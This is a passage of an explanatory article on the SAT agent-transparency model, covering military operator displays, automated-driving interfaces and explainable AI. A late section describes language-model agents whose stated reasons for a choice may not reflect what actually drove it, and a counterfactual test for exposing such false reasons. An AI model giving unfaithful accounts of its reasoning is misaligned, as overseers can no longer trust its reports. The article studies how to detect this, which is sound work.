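| "Fuel for 50 more minutes" | Level 1, because available fuel is part of the vehicle's current status | Level 3, because it predicts when the fuel will run out |
| Map shaded by wildfire risk | Level 1, where the 2014 report suggests a shaded map for current threats | Level 3, where the same report suggests shaded maps for levels of risk |
| "Found the target in 8 of its last 10 searches" | Level 2, which includes past performance | Level 3, which also includes past performance |
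| "Weather report is 3 hours old" | Level 2, as in the RoboLeader experiments | Level 3, as in the 2014 example of an old weather report |
| "Possible person by the stream, not confirmed" | Level 1, because it is what the aircraft currently perceives | Level 3, because the squad robot display grouped such doubts with uncertainty |

A third designer could also defend placing the first two items at Level 2. Chen and colleagues list how far a vehicle can travel on its fuel among the information that explains a plan, and they include risk in their general list for Level 2.

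Suppose both designers run an experiment that compares SAT 1+2 with SAT 1+2+3. Ann's SAT 1+2 display already contains all five items, so Level 3 adds none of them, but in Bilal's design Level 3 adds all five. If the items help people find the hiker, Ann may conclude that Level 3 is of little use, while Bilal may conclude that it is the most important level.

This is an extreme case because the five items are deliberately awkward. Most designers would put the aircraft's destination at Level 1 and "searching here because the hiker's phone last connected nearby" at Level 2. A fairly simple study could measure how often designers would disagree about a realistic set of items.

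Suppose two designers independently sort 30 items and agree on 21 of them, or 70 percent. If each used the three levels equally often, they would agree on about a third by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A low result would support the complaint about ambiguity. It would also show which items cause the most trouble, so the model's developers could add rules for them.

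More precise wording would settle some disagreements. A designer could place each item by whether it describes the present ("Fuel: 60 percent"), gives a reason ("chosen because it has the most fuel"), or makes a forecast ("will land with 15 percent").

The age of the weather report and the unconfirmed person are harder to settle this way, because both concern how far the operator should believe other information. One solution would be to let designers attach uncertainty to any level:

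| Level | What the operator might doubt |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Whether the shape by the stream is a person |
| 2 | Whether the weather report behind the chosen route is still accurate |
| 3 | Whether the aircraft will finish the search before dark |

The Army researchers had already partly done this when they labeled uncertainty separately, as the U in SAT 1+2+3+U. Dividing uncertainty into three kinds would let an experimenter test whether one helps more than another. In IMPACT, for example, many of the useful notes concerned assumptions behind a plan, so they would count as uncertainty about Level 2.

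### Why studies become hard to compare

When Bhaskara summarised the early experiments, she sorted their displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency, because the studies had named them differently. The medium displays all added the agent's reasoning, but the high ones had much less in common.

| Experiment | What the "high transparency" display added |
| --- | --- |
| Squad robot, 2016 | Predicted outcomes |
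| IMPACT, Mercado and colleagues | Predictions, including uncertainty |
| IMPACT, Stowers and colleagues | How well each plan should do |
| RoboLeader | The age of the report |
| Soldier route planning, 2015 | How a route would affect the total resources used |

Bhaskara concluded that it was unclear which information had increased trust. The squad robot and Mercado results on "high transparency" seem to conflict, but they may not, because the experiments tested different additions in different tasks.

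Descriptions of the fullest display in the Mercado experiment differ. In their 2018 article, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues say that it added projections, including uncertainty. Bhaskara's review describes the addition mainly as uncertainty, and credits it with helping people reject wrong plans. A reader of the review might decide to include uncertainty, while a reader of the 2018 article might decide that forecasts were just as important.

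The route-planning experiments show why designers can't assume that a "Level 3" result from one task will hold in another. Participants directed a team of soldiers, and in the second experiment also a robot, between checkpoints. According to Bhaskara, those who saw predictions of resource use in the second experiment used significantly more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. In the squad robot experiment, by contrast, predictions improved awareness. A forecast of total resource use and an icon for a robot's expected outcome may both belong at Level 3, but people have to interpret them differently.

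These differences also make it harder to combine the evidence statistically. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* covered ten studies of transparency in general and did not establish that it improves task performance on average across comparable studies. Transparency may still have an effect. Ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit, or harmful displays may have cancelled out useful ones.

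Narrative reviews, such as the one by van de Merwe and colleagues, have been more favourable, but Rajabiyazdi undertook her analysis because she saw shortcomings in such reviews. According to the summary of a talk she gave for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle", and contradictory results come from differences in how designers apply it, even in similar settings.

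If she is right about the cause, clearer levels would help researchers work out why the results differ. The results could still disagree, because two displays could follow the same definition exactly but not be equally easy to read. Researchers would also need to publish complete screenshots and lists of what each display contained, so others could group the studies by the information shown rather than by label.

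### How the model's authors could reply

Chen and her co-authors published the main texts on the model before the Halden report, but those texts contain arguments that answer some of the criticism.

The most persuasive defense is that the model is a guide for designers. In 2014, Chen and colleagues offered it as a foundation for transparent interfaces and used it to suggest what the IMPACT interface should show. They also asked other researchers to compare displays so that the field could compile guidelines. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, since a designer is less likely to forget fuel if it appears under all three levels. Ann and Bilal would also show the same five items if they both used all three levels.

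This reply is weaker when a designer leaves out a level, as Chen and colleagues say may be acceptable when time is short. If Ann and Bilal both show only Levels 1 and 3, Ann drops the aircraft's past record and the age of the weather report, while Bilal keeps all five items. Ann's operator might then unknowingly follow a route based on an old weather report because of a decision about categories that had nothing to do with the mission.

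Another reply is that displays ought to differ between tasks. In 2014, Chen and colleagues called for tests in several domains to find out whether the effects depended on context. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues present their three research programmes as examples of the model's use in different settings. A soldier watching a robot and an operator choosing between plans need different information, so expecting identical screens would be unreasonable. This reply answers the complaint that displays vary, but it does not explain why the same kind of information, such as the age of a report, should be placed at different levels.

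The 2018 revision provides another justification for the overlaps. Its feedback loop carries an agent's past results from projections to reasoning, so the same fact can reasonably appear at two levels. But the more the levels depend on each other, the less an experimenter can learn by adding them one at a time and attributing each improvement to the level just added.

Bhaskara takes a middle position. She calls the model "a good starting point" and wants researchers to find out which information helps in which situations, and why. She suggests measuring participants' situation awareness and the accuracy of their mental models (their understanding of how the agent works). Even if the levels stayed as they are, these measurements could show whether a piece of information helped people understand the agent or only changed their choices.

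If the model is mainly a design guide, researchers should also test it as one. They could give one group of designers the SAT model and another group only a description of the agent and its task, then compare how well operators make decisions with the resulting displays. The Army experiments compared fuller and sparser displays, which tested the value of additional information but not whether the model helps designers choose that information better.

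## Use in automated driving

The SAT model's three levels are difficult to apply to automated cars because a driver may have only seconds to take in a display and may not be looking at it. Some researchers testing displays for these cars have borrowed the idea of levels from Endsley's original theory, and others have combined that idea with their own schemes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the SAT model.

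### From operators to drivers and passengers

The RoboLeader participants trained before they began, but someone who buys or hires a car may get no training in what its symbols mean.

Drivers also respond to an agent differently from operators in IMPACT. IMPACT's planner waits for the operator to choose a plan, but a car acts immediately, so a driver who does nothing has in effect accepted its decision. In the 2014 usage matrix, this would count as proper use if the decision was correct and misuse if it was wrong, even if the driver was looking at a phone the whole time.

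How much a driver needs to know depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE grades this on its own scale, which has nothing to do with the SAT levels:

- At SAE Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in whenever necessary, with or without a warning.
- At SAE Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car asks.
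- At SAE Level 4, the car copes by itself in the conditions it was designed for, and the driver becomes a passenger.

The purpose of a display depends on the car's level of automation. It should make the car's mistakes visible to an SAE Level 2 driver and help an SAE Level 3 driver quickly understand what is happening. An SAE Level 4 passenger has no decisions to make, so the display can mainly explain the car's actions and reassure the passenger.

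*Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving* (Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard, 2015) describes two situations in which a driver who has been reading or writing needs information. The driver may want to check what the car is doing, or the car may hand back control, and then the driver must also work out what is happening on the road. *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles* (Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues) concludes that automated driving and the transition back to manual driving each require their own interface.

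The 2015 paper lists the time remaining in automated mode as necessary information, so that drivers can plan how to use that time. It also lists the driver's level of distraction and whether their hands are on the wheel. These two items resemble the "robot-of-human" information that Lyons proposed for military robots, but they are more urgent in a car, which may be about to hand control to a driver who is not ready.

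### A pedestrian behind a van

The time available may be short. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour past a row of parked vehicles when its sensors detect a pair of feet under a van. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop, and comes to rest after 24 metres and about 3.5 seconds.

The table gives a possible message for each SAT level. The times are based on assumed speeds of four words a second for reading and two and a half for a recorded voice.

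| SAT level | Message | Time to read | Time to hear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Braking to a stop." | 1.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 | "Person behind parked van, moving towards road." | 1.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 3 | "Will stop four metres before van. Pedestrian likely to cross." | 2.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| All three | 21 words | 5.3 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

A person who starts reading immediately finishes all three messages almost two seconds after the car has stopped, and a listener finishes about five seconds after.

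The Level 1 message is the easiest to leave out, because people can feel a car braking. But without a reason, they may mistake the braking for a fault. In a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues, an automated car braked suddenly for an obstacle. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reports that people who were told only what the car was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding its behaviour. People who were told both the action and the reason drove most safely but had the highest workload.

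A driver whose car cannot stop in time needs an instruction to steer or brake. A Level 3 forecast would only delay them, although this is the situation in which it would matter most.

A designer could save time by drawing a pedestrian symbol at the edge of the van, which shows the reason at a glance, and leaving the full sentence until the car has stopped. Several studies summarised by Avetisyan and colleagues found that explanations build more trust when they come before the car acts, but a car that has only just detected the feet has no time to explain first. Another study they cite, by Körber and colleagues, found that explanations given after the driver had taken over still improved understanding and did not reduce trust.

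Messages based on Endsley's levels would be different, because those levels describe the driver's knowledge of the street. A driver who received the message "Someone is about to step out" would not know from it whether the car had detected the person or was going to brake. Like the SAT model, the framework in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) treats transparency levels as information about the agent. In its Level 2 example, a driving assistant explains why it is adapting its help in bad weather.

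### Five augmented-reality displays

In *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, Pokam and colleagues (2019) evaluated five augmented reality interfaces, which lay images over a view of the real scene, with 45 participants. Each interface included some or all of four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) had identified as ones a machine can take over from a person.

A lane change illustrates the functions. The car detects a slow lorry ahead (information acquisition), calculates that it will soon catch up with it (information analysis), chooses to overtake (decision-making) and moves into the next lane (action execution). Information analysis is closest to SAT Level 2, while the other three mostly concern Level 1. None of them specifically covers the outcomes the car predicts.

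The results on situation awareness, discomfort and preference did not all agree. An interface with no transparency did not help participants understand their surroundings. Showing information acquisition and action execution seemed necessary, so a driver should at least be able to see what the car has detected and what it is doing. Participants preferred the most transparent interface, but preference is weak evidence that it worked best, as the usability scores in the Stowers experiment showed. Pokam and colleagues described these as first results that needed more analysis and did not list trust, workload or takeover among their measures.

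This experiment drew on several models. The 2015 design paper quotes Chen and colleagues' definition of transparency, but it takes its questions about the driver's needs from Endsley and its functions from Parasuraman. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as an application of Lyons's model, and list it among the experiments in which transparency had no effect on situation awareness. Participants in both driving experiments in their review only monitored the car, so neither experiment can show whether a display helps people take over control.

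The project's early design work also concentrated on motorways, partly to avoid considering pedestrians. A lane change there takes about six seconds on average, and the car can announce it beforehand. A display that suits this manoeuvre may show far more than a driver can absorb when the car brakes for a pedestrian behind a van.

### Explanations in six short videos

Avetisyan and colleagues tested explanations at different levels with 340 American drivers recruited online. Each participant watched six simulated drives, most of them involving unexpected behaviour such as a sudden stop. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to seven groups. One group received no explanation, and the other six each received one of three amounts of information, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice.

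In one video, the car stops abruptly, and a pedestrian then appears from behind a bus. The messages for this scene were:

| Group | Message added |
| --- | --- |
| L1 | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| L2 | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| L3 | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

The L2 group also saw the L1 message, and the L3 group saw all three. The levels came directly from Endsley, combined with Sanneman and Shah's framework for explainable AI. Because of this combination, L3 was meant to convey what would happen if the car did not act, whereas SAT Level 3 gives the expected outcome of the agent's plan.

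The researchers paused each video and asked three SAGAT-style questions, one for each of Endsley's levels. Every amount of explanation led to better scores than none, and the effect was large (η² = .253). But the scores of the L1, L2 and L3 groups did not differ significantly, so the simplest message seemed to provide most of the benefit. Adding a voice improved scores slightly (η² = .009).

Trust was significantly higher in the L2 group than in the L1, L3 and no-explanation groups, although the effect was fairly small (η² = .029). The L2 group also reported a higher workload than the L1 and no-explanation groups. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that its members worked harder to interpret the scene. They conclude that L2 raised trust and workload with or without a voice, but in their detailed comparisons, both differences came mainly from the text-only version.

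The researchers think the L3 message was redundant, because people who know that a pedestrian intends to cross can work out the danger. Its wording may also have reduced trust. A passenger who reads "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" could easily think the car is about to do so. A message such as "stopping in time" would have followed the 2014 advice to describe success instead of failure, and would have shown whether people objected to the forecast or only to the alarming number.

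Participants were more satisfied with L1 or L2 than with L3 when explanations were text only. With L3, they preferred voice as well. At the speeds assumed for the van example, the three messages take about four seconds to read and seven to hear, which is manageable in a video of 30 to 45 seconds. Participants had no other task and could not take control, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who have to react. *When2Talk* (2026) notes that people receive visual and spoken explanations differently when they are busy with something else.

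### When the car misses the hazard

If the car in the van example fails to detect the feet, it has nothing to explain and gives no alarm. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such "silent failures" at SAE Level 2, where the driver is supposed to catch them. Their 48 participants sat in a moving simulator and saw one of four displays on the windscreen:

- no added information;
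- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected;
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance;
- both the boxes and the path.

Wang and colleagues took the levels directly from Endsley. They used the boxes to support perception (Level 1) and the path to support projection (Level 3). The combined display therefore covers Levels 1 and 3 but gives no reasons, like the display for operators in a hurry. The early Army experiments did not test this combination.

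Each driver experienced six failures. The hazard was in plain view in three of them and initially hidden in the other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. During a failure, the display omitted the box that should have marked the hazard, drew a path into the hazard, or both. The driver had to notice the mismatch and brake or steer.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their own awareness higher than drivers who saw no added information, by 0.61 on a scale up to 7, and higher than drivers who saw the combined display. The planned path had more effect on trust, raising it by about 16 points when shown alone and 21 when shown with the boxes, on a scale where the overall average was 46.

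This increase in trust is worrying, because the car missed a hazard six times in one drive. By the standard of the 2014 SAT paper, a display that makes people trust such a car more has failed unless it also helps them step in. Drivers took over successfully in about 85 percent of the events, with an average of only 1.1 seconds to spare, and the display had no significant direct effect on whether they succeeded. But with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

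Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by improving awareness. Their statistical model multiplies the effect of a display on awareness by the relation between awareness and success. For the boxes, this gives:

indirect effect = 0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43

The indirect effect was significant for all three displays. For the planned path display, it was 0.33, but the estimated direct effect was −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. This negative estimate is too uncertain to show that the display did harm, but it is what one would expect if drivers who could see the car's plan noticed more and were also more inclined to let the car drive without intervening.

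The indirect effects also depend on awareness ratings that drivers gave after each event. A driver who has just failed to react to a pedestrian is likely to report low awareness for that reason alone, so performance may have influenced the ratings, rather than awareness influencing performance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. To support the ratings, they report that drivers who gave higher ones showed a pattern of brain activity associated with visual attention. They did not pause the drive to ask factual questions. They also did not measure workload, although they suggest that overload may explain the weaker result for the combined display.

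Conditions on the road mattered more than the display. Drivers had about a second more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start, and 0.6 seconds less at night. They also rated their own awareness lower at night. The paper's discussion states that it was higher and attributes this to extra vigilance, so designers should not rely on that explanation.

If the display draws no box around a pedestrian in plain view, the system has clearly failed, but the lack of a box beside a parked van means very little, because even a car that is working properly may not detect someone hidden behind it. The display could instead shade the areas that the car's sensors cannot reach, which would show the driver where to look.

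### Which levels helped

| Experiment | Source of the levels | Situation awareness | Trust | Workload | Takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pokam and colleagues | A mixture, including Parasuraman's four functions | Mixed results, but no transparency did not help | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Endsley, with a framework for explainable AI | Any level better than none, with no difference between levels | Highest with L2 | Higher with L2 than with L1 or no explanation | Not measured |
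| Wang and colleagues | Endsley | Self-rated awareness highest with detected objects alone | Higher with the planned path | Not measured | No significant direct effect |

Showing what the car has detected has the most consistent support. It improved awareness in the experiments by Avetisyan and Wang, and Pokam and colleagues considered it necessary. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022) found that the trust of 18 people in a simulator depended heavily on seeing other road users and the car's driving decisions, and less on information about the location.

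Avetisyan's trust results and the driving performance in Koo's experiment give some support for providing reasons, but workload was also higher with reasons in both studies. Forecasts did worse than in the squad robot experiment, where adding them brought the main gains in awareness. This may be because a driver can often see where a car is heading and feel how hard it is braking, while a soldier cannot easily guess how a detour will affect a robot's battery.

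These results do not support showing all three levels at once in an emergency. Adding Level 3 to the first two levels lowered trust in the video experiment without improving awareness, and in the simulator, combining Levels 1 and 3 led to lower awareness ratings than Level 1 alone. The results are better evidence for showing some information rather than none. Colley (2021) reports a similar pattern in a virtual reality study with 20 people, where four ways of visualising information all increased trust compared with no visualisation but hardly differed from each other.

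The case for showing all three levels is stronger when the driver has time to use them. Before a lane change on a motorway, a car could show the slow lorry ahead, the reason for overtaking it and the predicted time of return to the original lane. But no display in these experiments presented all three SAT levels to a driver who could also take over, so even this recommendation is based on the Army's work with operators. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) says that in most cases it is still unknown which information is most effective and how best to present it.

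Studies using videos and simulators may also not predict what people do on a real road. Wang's drivers practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single session, so they had reason to stay alert, whereas the owner of a reliable car may go months without a silent failure. Avetisyan and colleagues mention the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, in which the driver was using her phone, unaware of a pedestrian crossing the road. A box displayed on the windscreen would not have helped her unless something had first made her look up.

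## Use in explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop AI systems that can explain their outputs, show their strengths and weaknesses, and help people predict their behaviour. Many XAI methods explain a single output of a trained model. For example, a method might identify an applicant's debts as the main reason a bank's model rejected a loan. Chen and colleagues designed the SAT model for agents that act over time towards a goal, such as a robot travelling to a rally point. A loan model doesn't carry out a series of actions, so a designer applying the SAT levels to it has to work out what goals and projected outcomes would mean in its case.

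### Three levels of explanation

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) adapted Endsley's levels to cover both trained models and agents. The paper expands a version they published in 2020.

A Level 1 explanation covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. This is simple for a loan decision, but a large system can have far more inputs and outputs than anyone needs to see, so the designer has to choose the ones that matter to the user.

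Level 2 explains why the system made a particular decision. People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, called a foil, and the answer they need depends on it. For example, a loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused them but accepted a neighbour, or why it refused them instead of offering a smaller loan.

Level 3 explanations cover what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change to produce a different outcome. A user can predict the result of a change, which Sanneman and Shah call forward simulation, or find the change that would produce a desired result, which they call backward reasoning.

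A made-up scoring rule shows why Level 2 may not be enough. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 20, with amounts in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt

An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 scores 14, and the bank refuses the application. The Level 2 explanation is that debt took 16 points off the score. The applicant might then pay off £2,000, but that would raise the score only to 18, which is still too low. From Level 3 information, they would learn that they need to pay off £3,000.

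### How the levels compare

| Level | SAT model | SAFE-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, plans and actions | Inputs, outputs, decisions and actions, including a plan that a planner has produced |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it weighs | Goals, constraints, costs and rewards, or the features that influenced a model's output |
| 3 | The outcomes it projects, with their likelihood and uncertainty | What it will do next, and how different inputs, constraints or priorities would change the result |

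SAFE-AI moves goals from Level 1 to Level 2 because a goal can explain an action. The change is sensible, but it would affect experimental results. If knowing a robot's goal is what helps people understand it, adding Level 2 would appear to help under SAFE-AI but not under the SAT model, where Level 1 already includes the goal.

Plans are harder to assign to a single level. Sanneman and Shah place a planner's finished plan at Level 1 because it is the system's output, but they place a plan that an agent is already carrying out at Level 3 because it shows what the agent will do next. A planned route could therefore move from Level 1 to Level 3 once the operator approves it and the agent starts following it.

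SAFE-AI's main addition to the SAT model is questions about what would happen under different conditions. The fuel grid that Chen and colleagues adopted in 2014 already let an operator try out changes to a mission, but SAFE-AI makes such questions a defining part of Level 3. Uncertainty has a smaller role than in the SAT model. Sanneman and Shah discuss a system's confidence mainly as extra information that may help people calibrate their trust.

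Like the SAT model, SAFE-AI uses situation awareness to sort information about a machine. It takes its definition of awareness, a method for finding out what people need to know, and a way to test whether they know it directly from Endsley. In her 2021 briefing, Chen described the framework as "similar to SAT".

### A rover with two supervisors

SAFE-AI starts with what each person needs to know, rather than with what the agent could disclose, as the SAT model does. The designer identifies these needs using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, which involves listing a person's main goals, breaking them into smaller ones, identifying the decisions each one requires, and writing down the information needed for each decision at all three levels.

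Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with a rover searching another planet for water. The rover has learned which areas to explore and uses a trained image classifier to identify rocks, some of which are more promising than others. An engineer looks after the rover's condition, and a scientist follows its research. Both can request new actions. Their needs overlap, but not by much:

| Level | Engineer | Scientist |
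| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Terrain, battery level, planned path and next science task | Next science task, photograph of the rock and the type the classifier assigned to it |
| 2 | The cost of crossing each area, the power each task uses, and the reward the rover assigns to it | The reward for each task, the features behind the classification, such as colour, and its sensitivity to light |
| 3 | How far the rover can travel on its battery, and how much charge each task would leave | How the classifier would label the rock in different light |

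The SAT model would cover most of the engineer's column, because it concerns plans, constraints and expected results. According to Sanneman and Shah, it would miss information specific to the classifier, such as which features mattered and how a change in lighting would affect the label. It might also give each person more information than they need. Sanneman and Shah suggest starting with a SAT display, then removing what a particular user doesn't need and adding what is missing.

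The scientist's column shows why the additions are useful. If the classifier relies heavily on colour and the rover took the photograph at dusk, the scientist has a reason to doubt the label and can ask for another photograph at noon. An explanation of the rover's route would not reveal this problem.

To test the explanations, an experimenter would run a simulated mission and ask SAGAT-style questions about the rover. Sanneman and Shah give three for the engineer. The answers below use invented figures:

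| Level | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What is the current battery level? | 60 units |
| 2 | How much power does the rover need to reach the next location? | 35 units |
| 3 | Can it get there and complete the science task, which takes 30 units? | No, it is 5 units short |

A skilled engineer could work out the third answer from the other figures, but Sanneman and Shah point out that real calculations are often too complex to do by hand or in the time available. In those cases the rover should supply the forecast itself.

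Asking factual questions like these is safer than asking people whether an explanation is good or whether they feel they understand the system, as many XAI studies do, because people can be wrong about both. But the Level 2 question is a weak test of comprehension, because the engineer could read "35 units" off the screen without knowing why the rover chose that location. A better question would be why the rover is passing a closer rock on the way.

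Sanneman and Shah use the rover as an illustration and report no experiment with it. Others have used similar tests. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a study that compared XAI techniques using three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness. Each question had two to four answers, so guessing would produce a score of 25 to 50 percent. With so few questions per level, one person's score is weak evidence of their awareness, although averages across many participants can still be informative.

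In automated driving, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts SAFE-AI's levels to tell people what a car is doing and why. Avetisyan and colleagues also drew on the framework for their video experiment.

Sanneman and Shah also distinguish between the workload of a single explanation and that of all the explanations a person receives over a period. A clear two-line message may be easy to read once but exhausting if it appears every ten seconds. LIME, a common XAI method, can restrict each explanation to a few features, and its extension SP-LIME can limit the number of examples shown.

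### A fake-news detector

Chien, Yang and Yu (2022) applied the SAT model to XFlag, a system that flags fake news on social media and explains its decisions. XFlag classifies articles with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that processes text in order and retains information from earlier words.

To explain a verdict, XFlag uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the network's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the units in each layer until every word has a share. In its basic form, the rule for one unit is:

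relevance passed to an input = (input's contribution / total contributions) × unit's relevance

If a unit with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from three inputs, it passes back 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 to them. A display could then highlight the words with the largest shares. The highlighting shows which words influenced the verdict, but not whether the article is false, because a true report about a new drug could contain many of the same words as a fake one.

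Chien, Yang and Yu matched the explanations given by XFlag, a fake news detector, to the SAT levels to help users understand the system's goals (perception), see why it made its decisions (comprehension) and predict its uncertainty (projection). Their user study suggested that XFlag supported all three while adding little perceived workload. The result gives some support for using the levels outside military tasks, but understanding a detector does not guarantee better judgements about the news.

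The match is also inexact at Level 3. A squad robot can predict that a detour will drain its battery, but a detector that has labelled an article has no further action to predict. Its uncertainty is about whether the current label is correct. A Level 3 explanation in SAFE-AI's sense would describe which changes to the article would change the label. If deleting one sensational adjective were enough, the user would have good reason to be sceptical of the label.

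Results were less encouraging in an experiment with other explanations for automated fact-checking. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) reports that the explanations had limited effects on whether 180 participants agreed with the system or intended to share a story. The explanations did make participants' judgements more uniform, which the paper interprets as a sign that people relied on them. This uniformity helps when the system is right but means that more people make the same mistake when it is wrong.

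Chen's examples of XAI work that uses the SAT model also include a display for a "junior cyber analyst", an AI agent that helps senior human analysts find cyber threats. The SAT levels may suit this agent better than a fake-news detector, because an agent that takes part in an investigation has tasks to report and next steps to predict.

### Endsley on transparency and explanation

Endsley distinguishes transparency from explainability largely by the period each covers. In a talk, *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, she said that transparent displays support situation awareness best when they cover the present and the near future. Explainable AI mostly explains what a system has already done, and helps people build a mental model of how it works. She also divided the awareness a team needs into awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork.

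The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee that Endsley chaired, describes how explanations and displays are connected. Studying an explanation after a mission improves a person's mental model, which helps them interpret the display during the next mission. The committee expected people under time pressure to rely mainly on the display, and those with more time to use both.

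By this account, SAT Level 2 information can belong either during a task or after it. Operators could immediately use RoboLeader's reason, "due to Potential IED", to check its advice. A full description of how RoboLeader weighed every hazard would have suited a debriefing. The SAT levels sort information by content, so they don't specify when to show it.

Researchers disagree about how much information operators need during a task and how much they can get before or after it. As the National Academies describe the debate, one side argues that operators' mental models of learning systems will soon be out of date, which makes information during the task more important. The other side, for which the National Academies cite Miller, thinks that people in combat will be too busy to evaluate an AI system and need the information in training, briefings and reviews. The two sides are partly concerned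 with different kinds of information. A soldier can learn in a briefing that a robot struggles in fog, but needs a display during the task to learn that the robot's camera has just failed.

The report also summarises a 2012 model by Endsley and Jones that identifies uncertainty at every level of awareness. At Level 1, data may be missing, old or contradictory. The age of a weather report would fall under this level. At Level 2, the system may have combined or classified the data wrongly, and at Level 3, its forecast may be wrong. A fourth kind of uncertainty is whether a chosen action will have the desired result.

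### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model breaks a request into steps, writes instructions for other software and acts on the results. It resembles the Army's squad robot more than a loan model does, because it has goals and plans and can do damage while no one is monitoring it.

A hypothetical agent that books a conference hall could explain the booking at all three SAT levels. Level 1 might be "Booking Hall B for 12 May", Level 2 "It is the cheapest hall that seats 200", and Level 3 "The £500 deposit becomes non-refundable on 1 May". The organiser could then correct the date, mention that a sponsor has offered to pay for a better hall, or delay the deposit.

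People who build AI systems may not think of transparency in terms of the SAT model's levels. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) examined how early adopters who build systems of several language-model agents understand transparency. Some associated it with a visual display of how the agents communicate, such as a group chat or a business process chart, and others with being able to judge the quality of the output. One developer said that people usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens, and that the interactions between agents then matter for finding out why.

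This last view is close to what Endsley calls explainability, since developers use the record to reconstruct a past event. An organiser who has to approve a booking needs a much shorter display. A full log of the agents' messages might contain everything the SAT model requires, but the organiser would have to search for it. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends adapting the level of transparency to the task and to what the user already understands. In highly familiar tasks, people may need only Level 1 because they can infer the rest from the agent's actions.

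### When the stated reason is not the cause

Level 2 depends on the agent's reasons being available to display, as they were in Rao and Georgeff's landing system. MYCIN, an early medical program, could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. According to the National Academies, these lists improved people's trust and understanding but often were not good explanations for people. Even when a list was unhelpful, it was faithful, meaning that it described the process that had produced the answer.

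With more recent systems, an explanation can be helpful without accurately reflecting how the system works. LIME, for example, explains a complex classifier by building a simpler approximation of it, so the explanation is only as accurate as the approximation. Sanneman and Shah say that users need to know both how well a system does its task and how well it explains itself, because a model can classify well but explain its classifications poorly.

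The problem is harder to notice with language models. A model asked why it chose Hall B generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, so the answer may be fluent and sensible without describing the computation that led to the choice. Some agents write out their reasons before acting. This text can influence the action because the model reads it when producing the next step, but it may still omit a factor that mattered more.

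An experimenter can check an agent's stated reason for a choice by changing the facts and seeing whether the choice changes too. For example, an agent might choose Hall B in 100 requests and say that it was the cheapest, when Hall B was also first on the list. If price decides the choice, the agent should switch halls when Hall B is no longer the cheapest, but still choose it when only the list order changes.

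| Change to each request | Changed choices if price decides | Changed choices if list order decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hall B becomes the most expensive | About 100 | About 0 |
| Hall B moves to the end of the list | About 0 | About 100 |

This test checks a Level 2 answer by asking what the agent would do in a different case, which is a Level 3 question in SAFE-AI's sense. It can expose a false reason more easily than it can confirm a true one, because the experimenter may not think to vary the factor that matters. It also takes many runs, so an operator can't do it while waiting to approve a booking.

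The problem also affects SAGAT-style tests. If an experimenter asks participants why the agent chose Hall B and treats the agent's own explanation as the correct answer, participants who believe a false explanation will score well. To measure comprehension, the experimenter has to establish the agent's real reasons separately.

The Army's experiments largely avoided this difficulty because the researchers controlled what their simulated agents displayed. In the IMPACT experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's reasons were always accurate and helped people reject wrong plans. Unreliable reasons might not have helped. The National Academies cite evidence that even explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too much on automation.

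Ehsan and Riedl argue that language models are making it harder to open the "black box", especially for users without technical training, and that expectations of explainable AI should change. They recommend focusing on the human side rather than the algorithm alone.

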